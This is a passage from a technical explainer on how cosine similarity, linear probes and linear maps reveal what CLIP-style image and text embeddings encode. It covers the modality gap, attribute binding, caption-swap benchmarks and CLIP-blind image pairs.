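Some of the lag comes from badly chosen or ambiguous class names, such as "boxer". In Volkov's tests of SigLIP 2, replacing ImageNet's original class names with ones that OpenAI had revised raised accuracy from 81.1% to 83.5%, with no other change to the prompt. Radford and colleagues found that some datasets, including Flowers102, came without class names, so people had to supply them before running a similarity test.

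Captions also leave things out. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-Shot Transfer in CLIP*, give the example of a photo whose caption mentions a stop sign but not the blue sky and white clouds behind it. In their theory, an image and its caption have a topic in common, and their other details are unrelated once the topic is known. Let $f(x, y)$ be the similarity score of image $x$ and text $y$. Take one text $y_k$ for each of $K$ topics, and let $y^*$ be the text for the image's own topic. They prove that

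$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{(f(x,y_k) - f(x,y^*))/\tau}\right] \le \epsilon'$$

where $\epsilon'$ is small if training came close to the lowest achievable loss and the topics are easy enough to tell apart. The correct text always contributes exactly 1 to the sum. If a wrong text scores at least as high, the sum is at least 2 and its logarithm at least 0.69. So the similarity test can pick the wrong topic for at most a fraction $\epsilon'/0.69$ of images.

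This explains why similarity tests work on things that captions mention. The guarantee doesn't cover the sky or the clouds. It also assumes that the texts resemble real captions, and a bare class name doesn't. The paper points out that training can also introduce errors. If two photos in the same batch both show stop signs, the loss pushes each photo away from the other's caption, even though that caption fits.

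Alignment can be poor even when the class names are clear and the images are well separated. Bensaid and colleagues tested a version of DINOv2 that other researchers had connected to a language model using only 12 million captions. Classifying with the class names alone was more than 20 points less accurate than classifying with labelled images alone. The model's developers had kept the image encoder frozen while adding the text component, so the lower accuracy came from a poor match between names and images.

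Better use of the encoder's knowledge explains only part of the fitted weights' lead, though. With 16 labelled ImageNet photos per class, Bensaid's classifier raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 66.7% to 72.1%. On four altered test sets, which include sketches and deliberately difficult photos, the same weights raised average accuracy only from 57.2% to 58.5%, and on the difficult photos they did slightly worse than the text-derived weights. Most of the improvement was therefore specific to ImageNet's own images.

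### The modality gap

Image and text embeddings in CLIP-style models lie in separate cones, and a linear classifier can tell them apart perfectly. This separation is called the modality gap, and researchers often measure it as the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. Dhimoïla and colleagues review several proposed causes, including the contrastive loss itself and mismatched pairs in the training data.

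The gap looks like an obvious reason for text-derived weights to do badly, but a constant offset between the two groups need not affect classification. Suppose we add the same vector $c$ to every text embedding $t_k$, without rescaling. The score of class $k$ for image $z$ becomes

$$z \cdot (t_k + c) = z \cdot t_k + z \cdot c$$

The extra term $z \cdot c$ doesn't depend on $k$, so it changes every class's score by the same amount and their order stays the same. Moving all the text embeddings by the same vector, whether toward the images or away from them, therefore doesn't change any image's predicted label.

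Rescaling the shifted texts to length one can change the order, because it divides each score by a different number:

$$\frac{z \cdot t_k + z \cdot c}{\|z\|\,\|t_k + c\|}$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the photo was $(0.6, 0.8)$, "cat" was $(0.8, 0.6)$ and "dog" was $(0, 1)$. Adding $c = (1, 0)$ turns the texts into $(1.8, 0.6)$ and $(1, 1)$. The dot products rise from 0.96 and 0.80 to 1.56 and 1.40, so "cat" still leads by 0.16. But the new text vectors have lengths of about 1.90 and 1.41. After rescaling to length one, "cat" scores 0.82 and "dog" 0.99, so the predicted label changes to "dog". If all the text embeddings start with length one and have the same dot product with $c$, their new lengths are equal and rescaling doesn't change the order.

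Shifting the images can change predictions even without rescaling. Adding a vector $d$ to every image embedding adds $d \cdot t_k$ to the score of class $k$, which acts like the constant that a linear probe learns for each class. Bensaid and colleagues subtract the average image from the images and the average text from the texts, then rescale both, so their procedure can also change the order of the classes.

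In Dhimoïla's experiments, moving the averages together in this way left the two distributions well separated and made the models worse at matching images with captions, unlike removing the single-modality directions described earlier. The researchers prove that removing modality-specific information can't change the ranking when that information is orthogonal to the rest, because the dot product then depends only on what the image and text have in common. The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to a similarity test's accuracy, which depends on where the class names lie relative to one another and to the images.

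### One set of weights for unseen combinations

A classifier for "cat" should work on a cat in a library even if every cat in the training data was in a garden. Uselis and colleagues asked what embeddings must look like for this to happen. They describe each image by a list of concepts, such as animal, place and size, and set three conditions for the linear classifiers that read them:

- **Divisibility:** for every combination of concept values, some point in the space gets exactly those labels.
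- **Transferability:** a classifier fitted to any permitted subset of the combinations is right about all of them.
- **Stability:** classifiers fitted to different permitted subsets give the same probabilities for the same image.

Their main theorem covers concepts with two values each and weights fitted by gradient descent on the logistic loss. The permitted subsets can be all those with just over half of the combinations. Alternatively, they can be very small, with one starting combination and one more for each concept, which differs from the start in that concept alone. In both cases, the three conditions imply that the embedding of an image with concept values $c_1, \dots, c_k$ is a sum of one vector per concept,

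$$z = u_{1,c_1} + u_{2,c_2} + \dots + u_{k,c_k}$$

and that the change from one value to the other in any concept is orthogonal to the change in every other concept. The converse also holds in this setting. They show separately that the space needs at least $k$ dimensions, however many values each concept has.

A small example shows why additive embeddings aren't enough. Suppose a cat indoors has the embedding $(1, 1)$, a dog indoors has $(-1, 1)$, and going outdoors adds $(0, -2)$ to either. We fit a classifier to the two indoor animals and the outdoor cat. Gradient descent on separable data approaches the boundary with the widest margin, which here is the line where the first number is zero. The outdoor dog, at $(-1, -1)$, falls on the correct side.

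If going outdoors adds $(1.5, -2)$ instead, the embeddings are still sums, but the change of place is no longer orthogonal to the change of animal. The outdoor cat is at $(2.5, -1)$, and the fitted boundary is the same vertical line. The outdoor dog is now at $(0.5, -1)$, so the classifier labels it a cat. Weights of $(4, 3)$ would separate all four cases, since both cats score 7 and both dogs score -1, but fitting the three training examples doesn't produce them.

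When the weights come from text embeddings, the place shown in an image does not affect the choice between "cat" and "dog" if the difference between the two text embeddings is orthogonal to how the image embedding changes with the place. The theorem applies less directly here because it is about weights refitted on different subsets, whereas developers train CLIP once on one dataset.

Uselis and colleagues measured how close real encoders come to this geometry. They tested models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families on three sets of images in which several concepts vary systematically: simple drawn shapes, photographs of objects and rendered animals. To estimate the vector for a concept value, they averaged the embeddings of all images with that value. They then calculated how much of the variation among embeddings the sums of these vectors explain. Before this calculation, they kept only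 the directions used by linear probes and rescaled them to equal variance, so that one dominant concept couldn't inflate the result.

The sums explained 40% to 60% of the variation. Each trained model did better than an encoder with random weights, which reached 12% to 42% depending on the dataset. Directions for different concepts had an average absolute cosine of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 for the random encoder. The required geometry is therefore only partly present.

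Models whose embeddings were closer to sums also did better on new combinations. On all three datasets, they had higher accuracy when probes were fitted to 10% of the combinations and tested on others. The pattern held when the share used for fitting ranged from 0.1% to 99.9%, though it was weaker where accuracy was already near 100%. Closeness to sums and accuracy on new combinations are not fully independent measurements, since both rely on fitted probes.

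The researchers repeated the analysis with text-derived weights on the rendered animals, using prompts such as "A picture of a small object", and on images with unusual adjective-noun pairs. Models with more additive embeddings again had higher accuracy. But on the adjective-noun images, CLIP's text-derived weights supported orthogonality less clearly, with an average absolute cosine of 0.07 between an adjective and a noun and 0.10 between two nouns. SigLIP 2 also misclassified some images whose embeddings were close to the predicted sum, which suggests that the errors came from the text embeddings. The theory doesn't account for which attribute belongs to which object, so even a model that met all three conditions could confuse a red cube beside a blue ball with a blue cube beside a red ball.

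## Does a failed similarity test mean the information is missing?

A similarity test can do no better than chance at detecting information that a linear probe recovers almost perfectly from the same embeddings. The best-studied case is attribute binding, the ability to tell which attribute belongs to which object. "An orange square and a blue triangle" and "a blue square and an orange triangle" contain the same words, so a "bag of words" model, one that registers only which colours and shapes are present, can't tell the two scenes apart.

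### Caption-swap tests

The usual test gives a model an image and two captions, one correct and one with some words swapped, and checks which caption has the higher cosine similarity to the image. Guessing scores 50%. The ARO benchmark (Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) has such tests for attributes and for relations between objects. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran OpenAI's seven CLIP models on them. The models scored 61% to 63% on attributes and 51% to 54% on relations. Results like these gave CLIP a reputation for treating captions as bags of words.

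Hsieh and colleagues also found a flaw in the tests. Swapping words mechanically produces captions such as "The grass is eating the horse", which people can reject without seeing the picture. Vera, a language model that rates how plausible a statement is, scored 83% on attributes and 62% on relations without seeing any images, better than all 17 CLIP models in the study. Across three benchmarks, text-only models had the best score on nine of ten tests.

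A high score on these tests therefore proves little, but a low score is still informative because the flaw makes the tests easier. CLIP did badly even though the questions could often be answered from the wording alone.

The researchers built a replacement, also called SugarCrepe. ChatGPT wrote the wrong captions and was told to keep them fluent and sensible, and people removed any that happened to fit the image. The researchers then measured the gaps in plausibility and grammar between each correct caption and the wrong one, and dropped examples until gaps of any given size favoured the correct and wrong captions equally often. This brought the text-only models down to 49% or 50%. OpenAI's CLIP models scored 62% to 68% when the wrong caption swapped two attributes, and the best of the 17 models reached 75%, while people scored 100%. So on real photographs, CLIP's similarity scores seem to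 reflect binding a little, unless the captions still differ in some way that the two text-only models did not detect.

The flaw also made some attempted fixes look better than they were. NegCLIP fine-tunes CLIP with swapped captions as extra wrong answers. One version scored 94% on mechanically swapped captions, compared with 69% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. On SugarCrepe's swaps, the two scored 76% and 71%. Most of the apparent gain probably came from learning what mechanically swapped captions look like.

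### What probes find in the same embeddings

A model could fail these tests because its embeddings lack binding information, or because its image and text embeddings hold it in forms that don't match. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tried to separate the two explanations. They used three sets of artificial scenes with two objects each:

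- CLEVR has cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours.
- PUG:SPAR has pairs of animals that are blue, red, grass-covered or stone. The left animal is always blue or grass-covered and the right one always red or stone, so a probe could use position as a shortcut.
- PUG:SPARE, which the researchers made to remove this shortcut, has twelve animals in eight colours, with no link between colour and position.

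For the similarity test, they swapped the attributes in each caption. For the probes, they trained one linear classifier for each type of object to predict its colour or material. Each classifier used the frozen embedding of an image or a caption. They tested the probes on two-object combinations that were absent from training.

| Scenes | Similarity test | Probe on images | Probe on text |
|---|---|---|---|
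| CLEVR | 0.56 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The researchers conclude that both kinds of embedding contain the binding information and that CLIP fails when it compares them.

### A fairer baseline

The paper compares the probes' accuracy with 0.12, the score for guessing among eight colours. That baseline is too low. In PUG:SPARE the two animals never share a colour, so a probe that detected both colours but had no idea which animal had which would be right half the time. In CLEVR the objects share a colour in one scene out of eight, so the same probe would score

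$$\tfrac{1}{8}\times 1 + \tfrac{7}{8}\times\tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.56$$

Probes trained on CLIP's image embeddings still do well against this baseline. On both CLEVR and PUG:SPARE, they close about 90% of the gap between identifying which colours are present and identifying which object has each colour.

A second comparison gives the claim less support. Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders with CLIP's architecture, starting from random weights, to report which colours a scene contained without linking the colours to objects. Probes on these encoders reached 0.66 for CLEVR images and 0.85 for the captions. They take the drop from CLIP's scores as confirmation that bag-of-words models lack the structure needed for binding. But the caption score of 0.85 is much closer to 1.00 than to 0.56. The training did not stop the text encoder from keeping traces of word order, and it evidently kept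 many of them, so "bag of words" is a better description of the task these encoders learned than of what their embeddings contain.

For two-object scenes, the paper doesn't report probes on an untrained encoder with random weights. A follow-up, *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026), reports them, using a stricter measure. Its probe scores every possible coloured object, and a scene counts as correct only if both objects present outscore all the absent ones. Someone who knew both colours and both objects but had to guess the pairing would score about 0.5.

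| Encoder | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| DINOv2 (trained without text) | 0.79 | not applicable |
| CLIP | 0.88 to 0.96 | 1.00 |

A probe on an untrained image encoder reaches most of CLIP's score (the paper gives two figures for CLIP's images). This fits the earlier point from Pimentel and colleagues that even random weights can preserve the information in the input.

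In the two-object experiments, binding is linearly decodable from CLIP's embeddings, so a failed similarity test doesn't mean the information is missing. The paper also says that CLIP is "already aware" of bindings within each modality, which suggests that it learned them. The experiments give much weaker support for that claim, since on the stricter measure training added 40 points for text but only 17 to 25 for images.

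### More objects, and a search task

Koishigarina and colleagues also probed CLEVR scenes with up to ten objects. If a scene had several cubes, a prediction counted as correct only if it included all of their colours. Accuracy on text stayed above 0.8, while accuracy on images fell from about 0.9 with two objects to about 0.6 in the most crowded scenes.

The decline is less damaging than it looks, because knowing which colours are present, but not which objects have them, helps much less in a crowded scene. Ten randomly coloured objects show about six of the eight colours on average, so a probe guessing which of these belonged to the cubes would rarely get the whole set right. An accuracy of 0.6 with ten objects is therefore arguably better evidence of binding than 0.9 with two.

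The other experiment uses a search task from psychology. An image contains many green spheres and red cubes, and the task is to tell whether it also contains one red sphere. The red sphere's colour and shape both occur elsewhere in the scene, so only the combination is new. Linear probes on CLIP's image embeddings were right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, while a similarity test with suitable captions stayed at chance. Probes on an untrained encoder also stayed at chance, which makes the search task the clearest evidence that training contributed something to binding in images.

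A bag of words that kept exact counts could still pass, because a linear probe could compare the number of red things with the number of cubes. The two numbers are equal without the red sphere, and with it there is one more red thing. But in a scene of 35 objects this would take very precise counting, and CLIP did poorly when Radford's team tested it on counting, so binding is the more likely explanation. Each accuracy comes from only 100 test images and could easily be off by several points.

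### Repairing the match with a linear map

A four-dimensional example shows how two embeddings can both contain the pairing and still fail to match. Let the first coordinate record that orange and blue are present, and the second that a square and a triangle are present. The image encoder records the pairing in the third coordinate, and the text encoder records it in the fourth. For a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, the vectors are:

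- image: $(1, 1, 1, 0)$
- correct caption: $(1, 1, 0, 1)$
- swapped caption: $(1, 1, 0, -1)$

All three vectors have length $\sqrt{3}$. The image's dot product with each caption is 2, so both cosines are 2/3 and the similarity test does no better than chance. A probe on the third coordinate of the images, or the fourth coordinate of the captions, would be right every time.

Now apply this matrix to the captions, which moves their fourth coordinate to the third:

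$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&0&1\\ 0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The correct caption becomes $(1, 1, 1, 0)$, with a cosine of 1, and the swapped one becomes $(1, 1, -1, 0)$, with a cosine of 1/3. The matrix is not specific to this picture, since it would also give the right answer for a blue square and an orange triangle, whose image vector is $(1, 1, -1, 0)$.

Koishigarina and colleagues learned a matrix of this kind from data and called the method LABCLIP. They kept both encoders frozen, started from the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and trained it with CLIP's own contrastive loss, using swapped captions as extra wrong answers. For the CLIP model in their main experiments, the matrix has about 590,000 weights.

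| Scenes | CLIP | With the linear map | Fine-tuning all of CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.58 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.53 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

These scores cover only the test combinations, so CLIP's differ slightly from those above. The swapped captions were hardly necessary, since the map scored 0.95, 0.97 and 0.90 when the researchers trained it on correct captions alone.

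They also compared the weights of the image and text probes. Before the repair, the cosine similarity between the two sets was 0.09 to 0.20, so the two encoders stored binding along largely different directions. After the repair, it was 0.65 to 0.78.

The map is a trained classifier. The score $z \cdot A t$, for image embedding $z$ and text embedding $t$, uses weights fitted to matched pairs, so its success is the same kind of evidence as a probe's success. It shows that a linear map can align the two kinds of binding information, but CLIP's own scores don't use that information. A comparison with untrained encoders would have helped here too.

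The repair is weaker on photographs. A map trained on COCO, a large set of captioned photos, raised accuracy on SugarCrepe's swaps from 62% to 74%, and on ARO's attribute test from 63% to 69%. The largest gain was on an ARO test with jumbled captions, from 48% to 81%, but that test is open to the wording shortcut, because a map trained on jumbled captions can learn to give them low scores whatever the image shows. When jumbled captions were left out of training, accuracy was only 32% on that test but still 69% on SugarCrepe's swaps, so more than half of the improvement on SugarCrepe came from ordinary training on COCO.

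The repair with the COCO map also lowered CLIP's similarity-test accuracy on ImageNet from 56% to 46%. The map did not affect image probes, because it changes only the text embeddings.

### Coloured objects the map has never seen

The artificial test scenes paired objects in new combinations, but each coloured object had appeared in training. For example, if a test scene showed a brown cube beside a blue sphere, the training scenes had included brown cubes beside other things. Lewis and colleagues had built a harder dataset in which some coloured objects never appear in training. A LABCLIP map trained on this dataset scored 1.29%, and the CLIP model that Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned had scored 0.25%. When Koishigarina and colleagues reshuffled the data so that every coloured object appeared in training, the map scored 94.3%.

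The follow-up offers an explanation. Uselis and colleagues found that the embedding of a two-object scene is close to a sum of one vector per object:

$$f(x) \approx u_{o_1} + u_{o_2}$$

Such sums explained 84% of the variation in CLIP's image embeddings and 92% in its text embeddings, compared with 53% and 69% for untrained encoders. The researchers also edited CLEVR scenes by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's. Probes then gave the answer for the edited scene 98% of the time, or about 77% when the two objects shared a colour or shape. If "red cube" has its own vector, a linear probe can detect it directly.

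But the embedding of an unseen object is hard to predict from its colour and shape. The researchers trained small neural networks to predict a scene's embedding from a list of its colours and shapes, then tested them on coloured objects left out of training. For CLIP's image encoder, the best predicted embeddings gave the right colours and shapes 97% of the time but the right coloured objects only 17% of the time. For the text encoder, the figures were 100% and 21%. Both encoders seem to store each coloured object more or less separately, so a map between the encoders would have to learn them one by one.

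Adding up object embeddings also works less well across modalities than within one. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) reports that text embeddings of single objects, such as "large red rubber sphere", retrieved images by their attributes very well. Averaging several of these embeddings into one query found the right image in the top ten in 9% of searches, compared with 23% for ordinary CLIP.

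Models with one vector per image can learn both to recognise concepts and to bind them (track which attributes belong to which object), at least on symbolic data. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) lists geometric conditions that an ideal CLIP space would have to meet, including that images with the same objects and attributes in different pairings must not have parallel embeddings. Uselis and colleagues cite it among works that suggest a trade-off between recognition and binding, and they present a counterexample. They trained small pairs of encoders from scratch on sequences of symbols that stood for scenes and descriptions, and scored them by cosine similarity. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy on unseen objects jumped from below chance to nearly perfect when the share of objects seen in training rose from 30% to 40%. With only 400 possible objects, the models needed to see about half of them.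 The models also recognised individual concepts well.

The embeddings of the successful models fitted a formula that multiplies the vectors for an object's attributes as well as adding them, but CLIP's embeddings did not. Experiments with simple coloured squares as images gave similar results. A shared space can therefore support binding that extends to new objects, at least with data this simple, so CLIP's failure isn't an inevitable result of using cosine similarity.

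### The argument that vision and language cannot be matched

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, they argue that no linear map can match vision and language representations in general, and that larger models won't change this because the two kinds of data contain different information. They are arguing against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that sufficiently well-trained models converge on equivalent representations whatever their input.

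In their theory, each concept $i$ has a vector $v_i$ in one space, such as the average embedding of many zebra photos, and a vector $w_i$ in the other. A perfect match is a linear map $T$ with $T(v_i) = w_i$ for every concept. Their central theorem states that $T$ exists if and only if every linear relation in the first space also holds in the second:

$$\text{if}\quad c_1 v_1 + \dots + c_n v_n = 0 \quad\text{then}\quad c_1 w_1 + \dots + c_n w_n = 0$$

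for any choice of the numbers $c_1, \dots, c_n$.

One direction holds because the linear map $T$ preserves sums and differences. If "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" in the first space, the same equation holds in the second. Analogies are a special case. If "king" minus "queen" equals "man" minus "woman" in the first space, that equation also holds in the second.

By another theorem, if every pair of concepts has the same dot product in both spaces, a linear map exists between the spaces that preserves all distances. If the dot products differ, no distance-preserving map exists, but a linear map that stretches the space still might. In the four-dimensional example, the two possible images have a cosine of 1/3 with each other, and so do the two captions, so the theorem guarantees a distance-preserving map. If the text encoder instead recorded the pairing only faintly, as $(1, 1, 0, 0.1)$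 and $(1, 1, 0, -0.1)$, the captions' cosine would be 0.99 and no distance-preserving map could match them to the images. A map that moved the fourth coordinate and multiplied it by ten would still match them exactly.

### What the measurements show

Gideoni and colleagues first compared similarities on COCO. They took pairs of photos and measured the cosine between the two images and the cosine between their captions. In about 2% of cases, the two cosines differed by more than 0.4. They then calculated the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the cosines from various pairs of models, relative to the difference between two similar text models:

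| Models compared | Relative difference |
|---|---|
| Two text models | 1.0 |
| Two sizes of DINOv3 | 1.3 |
| DINOv3 and a text model | 3.3 |
| CLIP's image encoder and CLIP's text encoder | 2.9 |
| DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder | 10.9 |

This measure is poor evidence of a divide between vision and language. Models differ in how high their cosines run overall, and the measure counts that offset as a difference in structure. The paper emphasises that the difference between vision and text is about three times the difference within either, but by far the largest difference, in the last row, is between two image encoders.

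The second measurement used 15,455 analogies among 746 concepts, such as Paris ($A$) is to France ($B$) as London ($C$) is to the UK ($D$). The researchers collected photos of each concept and checked whether the vector for $B - A + C$ had $D$ among its ten nearest concepts. Text models succeeded more than 75% of the time and vision models less than 45%. The researchers think vision models did worse because abstract concepts, countries and cities are hard to show in a picture.

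This is better evidence that the two kinds of embedding are organised differently, but it doesn't establish that no linear map exists. The theorem is about exact relations, whereas analogies in real embeddings are approximate. In a space of 768 dimensions, the width of a typical base-size vision model, 746 averaged embeddings will normally satisfy no exact linear relation. The theorem's condition then holds automatically, and for any set of targets, some linear map sends the embeddings exactly to them. Such a map would do little more than memorise those pairs, and there would be no reason to expect it to work on a new concept.

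The direction of the map matters too. Analogies that hold in language but not in vision are evidence against a linear map from language to vision, but not against one from vision to language, because a map can create a relation by discarding the information that broke it. In the paper's example, four concepts are at 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one space and at $(1,1)$, $(2,1)$, $(3,2)$ and $(4,2)$ in the other. No linear map takes the first set of points to the second, but dropping the second coordinate recovers the first set.

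### Do the two results conflict?

The two papers require different things of a linear map. Gideoni and colleagues ask for one that puts every concept in exactly the right place. The LABCLIP map $A$ only has to score the correct caption above the wrong one:

$$z \cdot A t_{\text{correct}} > z \cdot A t_{\text{swapped}}$$

This can hold even if the images contain much that the captions leave out. As Gideoni's team points out, the caption "green" doesn't convey the shade, and no map, linear or otherwise, can recover it. But the caption-swap test on the artificial scenes requires only the colour or material of each object, not the shade, and the captions give that.

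The two sets of experiments agree on new concepts. Gideoni and colleagues connected frozen vision and language models with small adapters, which they trained on data that excluded images and captions of a few concepts, such as zebras and pizzas. The vision model could classify these concepts, and the researchers checked that the language model recognised them too.

| Model | Removed concepts detected | Detected when trained on all the data |
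|---|---|---|
| Small retrieval model | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Small captioning model | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters) | 21.5% | 87.3% |

More complex adapters barely helped the small models. LLaVA described one zebra as a "black and white striped giraffe". The researchers suspect that the filter for LLaVA missed a few images of the removed concepts, since stricter filtering roughly halved LLaVA's score.

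These failures resemble LABCLIP's collapse on coloured objects that were absent from its training data. Gideoni and colleagues attribute the failures they found to permanent differences between images and text. But an adapter trained on a limited range of objects may have had too little data to learn where to place a zebra, even if the image and text spaces could be matched well with enough examples. The small models that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch went from failure to near-perfect binding as their training data covered more of the possible objects. Varying the number of concepts in the adapters' training data would help decide between the two explanations.

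Gideoni's team also trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different vision encoders. Versions whose encoders were better aligned with the language model tended to do better on four benchmarks of known failures, including Winoground, a caption-swap test. The team acknowledges that this is a correlation and that nobody has yet shown that fixing the misalignment reduces the failures. The LABCLIP experiment comes close to showing this for attribute binding in CLIP, because it changed only how the encoders' outputs were compared.

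## Do near-identical image embeddings mean lost detail?

Researchers also use cosine similarity to compare two images. Some have argued that if two visibly different images have nearly identical embeddings, and therefore a high score, the image encoder must have missed the difference. A generative vision-language model that uses the same encoder would, on this view, be unable to recover it.

### CLIP-blind pairs

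This argument comes from *Eyes Wide Shut?* by Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024). They searched large image collections for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, and called them "CLIP-blind" pairs. They chose 150 pairs, looked for the detail that CLIP had apparently missed in each, and wrote simple questions about it, such as whether a dog faces left or right. In the resulting benchmark, MMVP, a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing scores 25%.

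In tests from late 2023, LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7% and GPT-4V scored 38.7%. Every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, so they got both questions right in at least 91% of the pairs.

Tong and colleagues concluded that CLIP's encoder was probably a bottleneck. They sorted the questions into nine types, such as orientation and counting, and found a correlation of 0.87 between CLIP's scores and LLaVA-1.5's across the types. The correlation was 0.71 for InstructBLIP, which also uses CLIP's encoder, but it was slightly higher for Google's Bard (0.79) and Gemini (0.72). Some types of question may simply be hard for most models.

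### How similar vectors can be easy to separate

Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.95 are $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.95} \approx 0.32$ apart, at an angle of about 18 degrees. Whether a classifier can use that distance depends on whether the difference points the same way in every pair.

Suppose each photo's embedding is

$$z = \sqrt{1-\delta^2}\,s \pm \delta d$$

where $s$ is a unit vector for the scene and $d$ is a unit vector orthogonal to every $s$. The sign is plus if the dog faces left and minus if it faces right. The two versions of a scene have a cosine of $1 - 2\delta^2$, which is 0.95 when $\delta \approx 0.158$. But $d \cdot z$ is +0.158 for every left-facing dog and -0.158 for every right-facing one, so a linear rule that checks its sign is always right. If two scenes are orthogonal to each other, their left-facing versions have a cosine of only 0.025. Cosine similarity groups these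 photos by scene, while the linear rule groups them by direction.

Real scenes would not be exactly orthogonal to $d$. If their directions were spread evenly in 768 dimensions, a scene's own component along $d$ would typically be about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$, small enough that the rule would almost always be right. At a cosine of 0.995, $\delta$ falls to 0.05 and the rule would be right about 92% of the time. But if the difference pointed in an unrelated direction for each scene, a rule learned from some scenes would not work on others.

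Even CLIP's own similarity test could tell such images apart. Suppose the cosine similarity between the two captions is also 0.95. If the captions differ in the same direction as the images, each image's similarity to its own caption can be 0.05 higher than its similarity to the other caption. At a temperature of 0.01, that gives the correct caption a probability of 99.3%.

### The same frozen encoder inside LLaVA

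Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings*, tested the argument on pairs of photographs from the What'sUp benchmark. Each pair shows the same objects in two arrangements, such as a dog to the left or right of a table. The researchers gave CLIP two captions to choose from and asked LLaVA-1.5-7B a question. Both models used the same frozen image encoder, CLIP-ViT-L/14-336px.

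| Difference between the photos | Average cosine of a pair | CLIP, both right | LLaVA-1.5, both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right (set A) | 0.995 | 2% | 98% |
| On or under (set A) | 0.971 | 23% | 60% |
| Left or right (set B) | 0.955 | 11% | 100% |
| In front or behind (set B) | 0.902 | 8% | 97% |

CLIP's 2% is far below the 25% expected from guessing because CLIP nearly always chose the same caption for both photos in a pair. That gets one photo right and one wrong, so its accuracy on individual photos was 49%. LLaVA got almost all of the same pairs right, even though their image embeddings had the highest average cosine similarity in the table.

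A generative model's failure is not good evidence that information is missing, either. Phi-3-V, another generative model with a frozen vision encoder, got every left-right pair right but only 14% of the front-behind pairs. LLaVA was also sensitive to wording, and Li and colleagues used the questions that worked best for it, though lucky wording could hardly produce 98%.

On MMVP, the benchmark built from CLIP-blind pairs, LLaVA's advantage was much smaller. It got 25.3% of pairs right, compared with CLIP's 14.0%. LLaVA's accuracy on individual questions was 61.7%. Together, these two LLaVA scores imply that it got both answers right in 38 pairs, one right in 109 and both wrong in only 3. Guessing would produce about as many pairs with both wrong as with both right, so LLaVA wasn't purely guessing, even though its pair score looks like it was. CLIP wasn't either, since its figures are 21,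 122 and 7.

The researchers also tried a more lenient score, under which a model succeeds if it favours the first answer more strongly for the first image than for the second. Guessing would score 50%, while CLIP scored 64% and LLaVA 73%. Both models therefore picked up many differences between the images, but too weakly to change their answers.

Changing how LLaVA generates text also raised its MMVP score, from 25.3% to 31.3%, without changing the encoder. At each step, the method compares the word probabilities with and without the image, then boosts the words that the image makes more likely. Tong and colleagues had reached the same score by adding DINOv2's features to CLIP's. Their improvement is therefore weak evidence that CLIP's features lacked the necessary information, though DINOv2's features may have supplied details that CLIP's did not.

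### One pooled embedding and 576 patch vectors

LLaVA normally uses the image encoder's patch vectors. It does not receive the embedding whose cosine similarity Tong's team measured. The encoder divides an image into 576 patches and produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each, or about 590,000 numbers in total. It also produces an extra vector called the class token, which CLIP projects into the shared space to get its embedding, a single pooled summary of the image with 768 numbers.

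LLaVA's success on the What'sUp photographs shows that the encoder's output contains the positions of the objects, but it doesn't show that the pooled embedding contains them. In a later version of the paper, *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP with the Same Vision Encoder*, Li and colleagues trained a LLaVA model that received only the class token, and its accuracy was near chance or below. The class token may have lacked the information, or contained it in a form that the language model did not learn to use from this training.

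They also checked whether LLaVA did better only because of its training data, which includes about 13,000 examples with phrases such as "on the left". After fine-tuning on the same data with its image encoder frozen, CLIP still scored near chance at telling left from right. Adding captions with left and right swapped as wrong answers didn't help, and neither did using a much larger text encoder. Some of these runs paired unchanged image embeddings with a text encoder trained to distinguish left from right, so their failure is some evidence that the pooled embedding lacks a consistent direction for position. A linear probe fitted to many left and right photographs would test this more directly.

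Other experiments suggested that the patch vectors and explicit information about their positions were important to LLaVA's success. The question in the prompt also mattered. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA to produce a single vector for each image, which they could compare with captions by cosine similarity, as with CLIP. They kept the vision encoder frozen.

| Pairs right | MMVP | MMVP-VLM (a version for CLIP-style models) |
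|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 14.0% | 20.7% |
| LLaVA as an embedding model, with the question | 30.0% | 37.8% |
| LLaVA as an embedding model, without the question | 9.3% | 11.9% |

So a single vector and a cosine score can distinguish these images better if the model receives the question before it computes the vector. CLIP has to summarise an image without receiving the question.

The pooled embedding keeps some fine detail. CLIP's 64% on the lenient score came from pooled embeddings alone, and Koishigarina and colleagues used probes to recover from them which object had which colour. For left and right in the What'sUp photographs, there is good evidence that the patch vectors contain the information, but not that the pooled embedding does.

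### Charts

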